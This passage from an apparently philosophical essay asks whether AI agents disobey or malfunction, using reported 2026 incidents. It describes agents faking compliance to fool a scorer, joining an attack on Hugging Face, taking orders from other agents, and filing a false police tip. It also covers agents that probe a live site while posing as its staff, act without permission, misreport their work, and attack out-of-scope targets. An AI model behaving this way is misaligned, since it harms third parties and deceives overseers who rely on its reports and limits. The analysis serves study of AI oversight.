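The agents' attempts to fake compliance are better evidence that they understood the instruction than anything they wrote about authorisation. They soon worked out how to produce the codes that were supposed to prove success, without using the specified flaw. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained this way, so they spent days trying to make it look as if they had used the flaw. That would have been hard to do without some grasp of what the instruction required. Their written reasoning is weaker evidence because such reasoning can be a poor guide to what produced the behaviour, as Claude 3.5 Haiku showed when it gave a false account of how it did addition.

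It also suggests that, in Hart's terms, the agents acted as if they were obliged to follow the instruction but had no obligation to. Like motorists who slow down only for speed cameras, they treated the instruction as a condition for getting a score and showed little sign of accepting it as a standard for their own conduct.

One agent decided not to join the attack. A reader commenting on a forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour "virtuous agents". In METR's paraphrase, the agent's reason was that the activity was malicious. If that was its only reason, it complied with the limits of its task without obeying them, since it would have stayed out whatever its instructions said.

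The agents disregarded OpenAI's instructions, but many took orders from one another. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it. An agent deciding whether to risk its own run for an experiment wrote, "We should obey collective." Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to his data, and dropped the idea when one agent vetoed it. Nobody had given these agents authority over each other. A researcher told METR that training to collaborate might explain their behaviour. If so, they responded more to whether a message was phrased as an order than to whether the sender had the right to give one.

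METR describes the limits of its investigation at length. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions, though a commenter on the forum version criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents reading the transcripts had misled it.

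### Orders with gaps in them

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent police a false tip about a homicide, possibly without breaking any instruction. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. The model was told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in a police tip form as someone who might have seen a person matching the description, although the page contained no description.

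The order didn't say whether "destructive" covers a false murder tip, just as a sentry's orders might not say what to do about an ambulance. Most people would probably say it does, since a false tip could waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person. If they're right, the model misapplied the word. Even if the word doesn't cover false tips, the model was wrong to lie to the police, and it shouldn't have needed an order to avoid doing so.

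Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that the same disclosure included a federal form that agents submitted after Anthropic had explicitly told them not to. Whether this was disobedience depends on whether the agents had registered the instruction when they submitted the form.

Sometimes agents overreach partly because they are doing as they are told. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) describes an experiment in which Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up. About forty of them began probing Epoch's live website, and some posed as its staff, although nobody had told them to do either. Trajectory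 Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

These agents seem more overzealous than rebellious. An agent that stopped and explained that the problems didn't exist would have behaved much better, but would have broken the instruction the researchers repeated most.

Other agents never received the rule they broke, so they did not disobey it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that exposed a company's passwords in ten sessions over three weeks because the project's instructions had sent it to a file that contained them. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, the security company that found the leak, says that agents don't know a company's rules or retain them between sessions, and that they sometimes do things even after being specifically told not to.

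### Going ahead without asking

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives two reasons. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

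Acting without permission isn't necessarily disobedience, because the user may never have said no. The false reports suggest disobedience more strongly, but interpreting them requires knowing what the model left out. If it mainly omitted steps the user would have objected to, it was probably registering the user's limits in some way, but if it omitted harmless steps just as often, it was probably only bad at keeping records.

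Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. This fits the GitHub case, where the earlier models' results had stayed private because those models did not persist.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says that in some tests the model kept attacking simulated targets after being told that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason was false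 whenever the model had been told the rule about scope.

The institute noted that the model may have behaved as it did because it recognised the simulation. Attacking simulated targets would not violate an order that protected only real ones. But the instruction about scope was part of the exercise, and the institute counted the attacks as failures to follow it.

### Disobedience or malfunction

Calling an agent disobedient implies that it recognised the instruction. A lift that stops at the wrong floor hasn't disobeyed anyone, because it never recognised that someone wanted the fourth floor. Many people in computer security would describe AI agents the same way. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, told ITPro that an agent optimises for completing its task and "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

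This view has the advantage of keeping attention on the people who build and use the agents. Another security officer told ITPro that a company remains accountable because it selected the system and decided what authority to give it. But the company would also be accountable if the agent disobeyed, just as a farmer whose dog ignores his whistle and kills a neighbour's sheep still has to pay for the sheep.

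"Malfunction" may not be the right word for what happened at Hugging Face, either. A calculator with a melted cog no longer does what its makers built it to do. But training may have given the agents a tendency to get high scores by any available means, in which case they were working much as they had been trained to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) attributes cheating on hard tasks to training that rewards outcomes rather than honest effort. In Millikan's terms, getting the score could then be the agents' proper function, even though their developers wanted something else. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour in July, so this remains a conjecture about that case.

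The choice of word matters because each description suggests a different remedy. Repeating an instruction should help an agent that has forgotten it. Repetition will help less if the agent has the instruction in view but gives more weight to its score, though removing impossible tasks might help in that case. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts a checker will see needs a check it can't anticipate.

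The Hugging Face agents made that kind of adjustment for a scorer that didn't exist, whereas a machine with a melted cog makes no such adjustment. "Disobedience" therefore fits their case better than "malfunction", as long as it means only that they took in the instructions and didn't comply, and doesn't imply resentment or any view about OpenAI's right to command. "Malfunction" fits an agent that forgets its instructions over a long run. Neither word fits the assistant that leaked the passwords, because it mostly followed the project's instructions.

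### How often agents depart from instructions

The available rates measure quite different things:

| What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through software that others rely on | 29.2% |
| The same for GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| The same for GPT-5.5, in a smaller set of tests | 0% |
| Successful runs that involved cheating, on tasks of eight hours or more, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | at least 16% |
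| Professionals who confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, in a survey by the firm Salt Security that Cross reports | 49.8% |

None of these results measures how often agents disobey in ordinary use. The AI Security Institute ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. METR's figure leaves out unsuccessful runs, and cheating doesn't always break an explicit instruction. The survey counts suspected incidents, and a respondent could answer yes because of one unauthorised action in a year, even if the agents had carried out thousands of instructions.

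The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of them. But at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent of the agents using the message board took part. The first figure may be low because few agents found the board, rather than because many would have refused to join.

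Even the worst of these rates is far from the situation in §345, where nobody ever obeys. GPT-6 Astra didn't complete an attack in about 70 per cent of its runs, though it may have begun one in some of them. METR's own investigation is a more telling example. The investigators gave instructions to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing that the same model had taken part in the attack, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work contained errors and needed checking, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the agents were misleading them. They still found it worthwhile to instruct the agents, and METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without such help.

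### Pointless for one kind of task

The threshold for when a builder's call is worth making was based only on the effort of calling, because that is all the builder loses if his assistant ignores him. An AI agent that departs from its instructions may break into someone's server, so the threshold for instructing an agent has to include the expected harm as well.

Suppose an agent does a job worth 100 in 99 runs out of 100, but causes damage of 200,000 in one run out of 1,000. The average benefit per run is 99 and the average damage is 200, so the agent should not be given the job, even though it nearly always does what it is told. If it did the same job on a computer with no outside connection, the damage might be close to zero and the instruction well worth giving. A model that nearly always complies can therefore be worth instructing for some kinds of task but not for others.

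Prohibitions can become pointless in a way that is closer to §345. If agents went out of scope just as often with "Stay within scope" in the prompt as without it, there would be no reason to include it, even if "Fix this bug" worked as well as ever. An experimenter could test this by running the same tempting scenarios with and without the sentence.

Developers already act as if some prohibitions are not enough on their own. After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. OpenAI built a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. A landowner does something similar when he puts up a fence because walkers ignore his "Keep out" sign. The sign's meaning hasn't changed and walkers still understand it, so the case fits the pointlessness reading of §345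 on a small scale.

An agent's failure to obey prohibitions may also limit which tasks it can be given. A useful agent needs tools and some freedom to use them, so technical barriers can't replace every prohibition. If an agent can't be trusted to obey the remaining prohibitions, it can't safely be given the task, even if it is very good at it. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult work without help, but OpenAI still decided not to release it.
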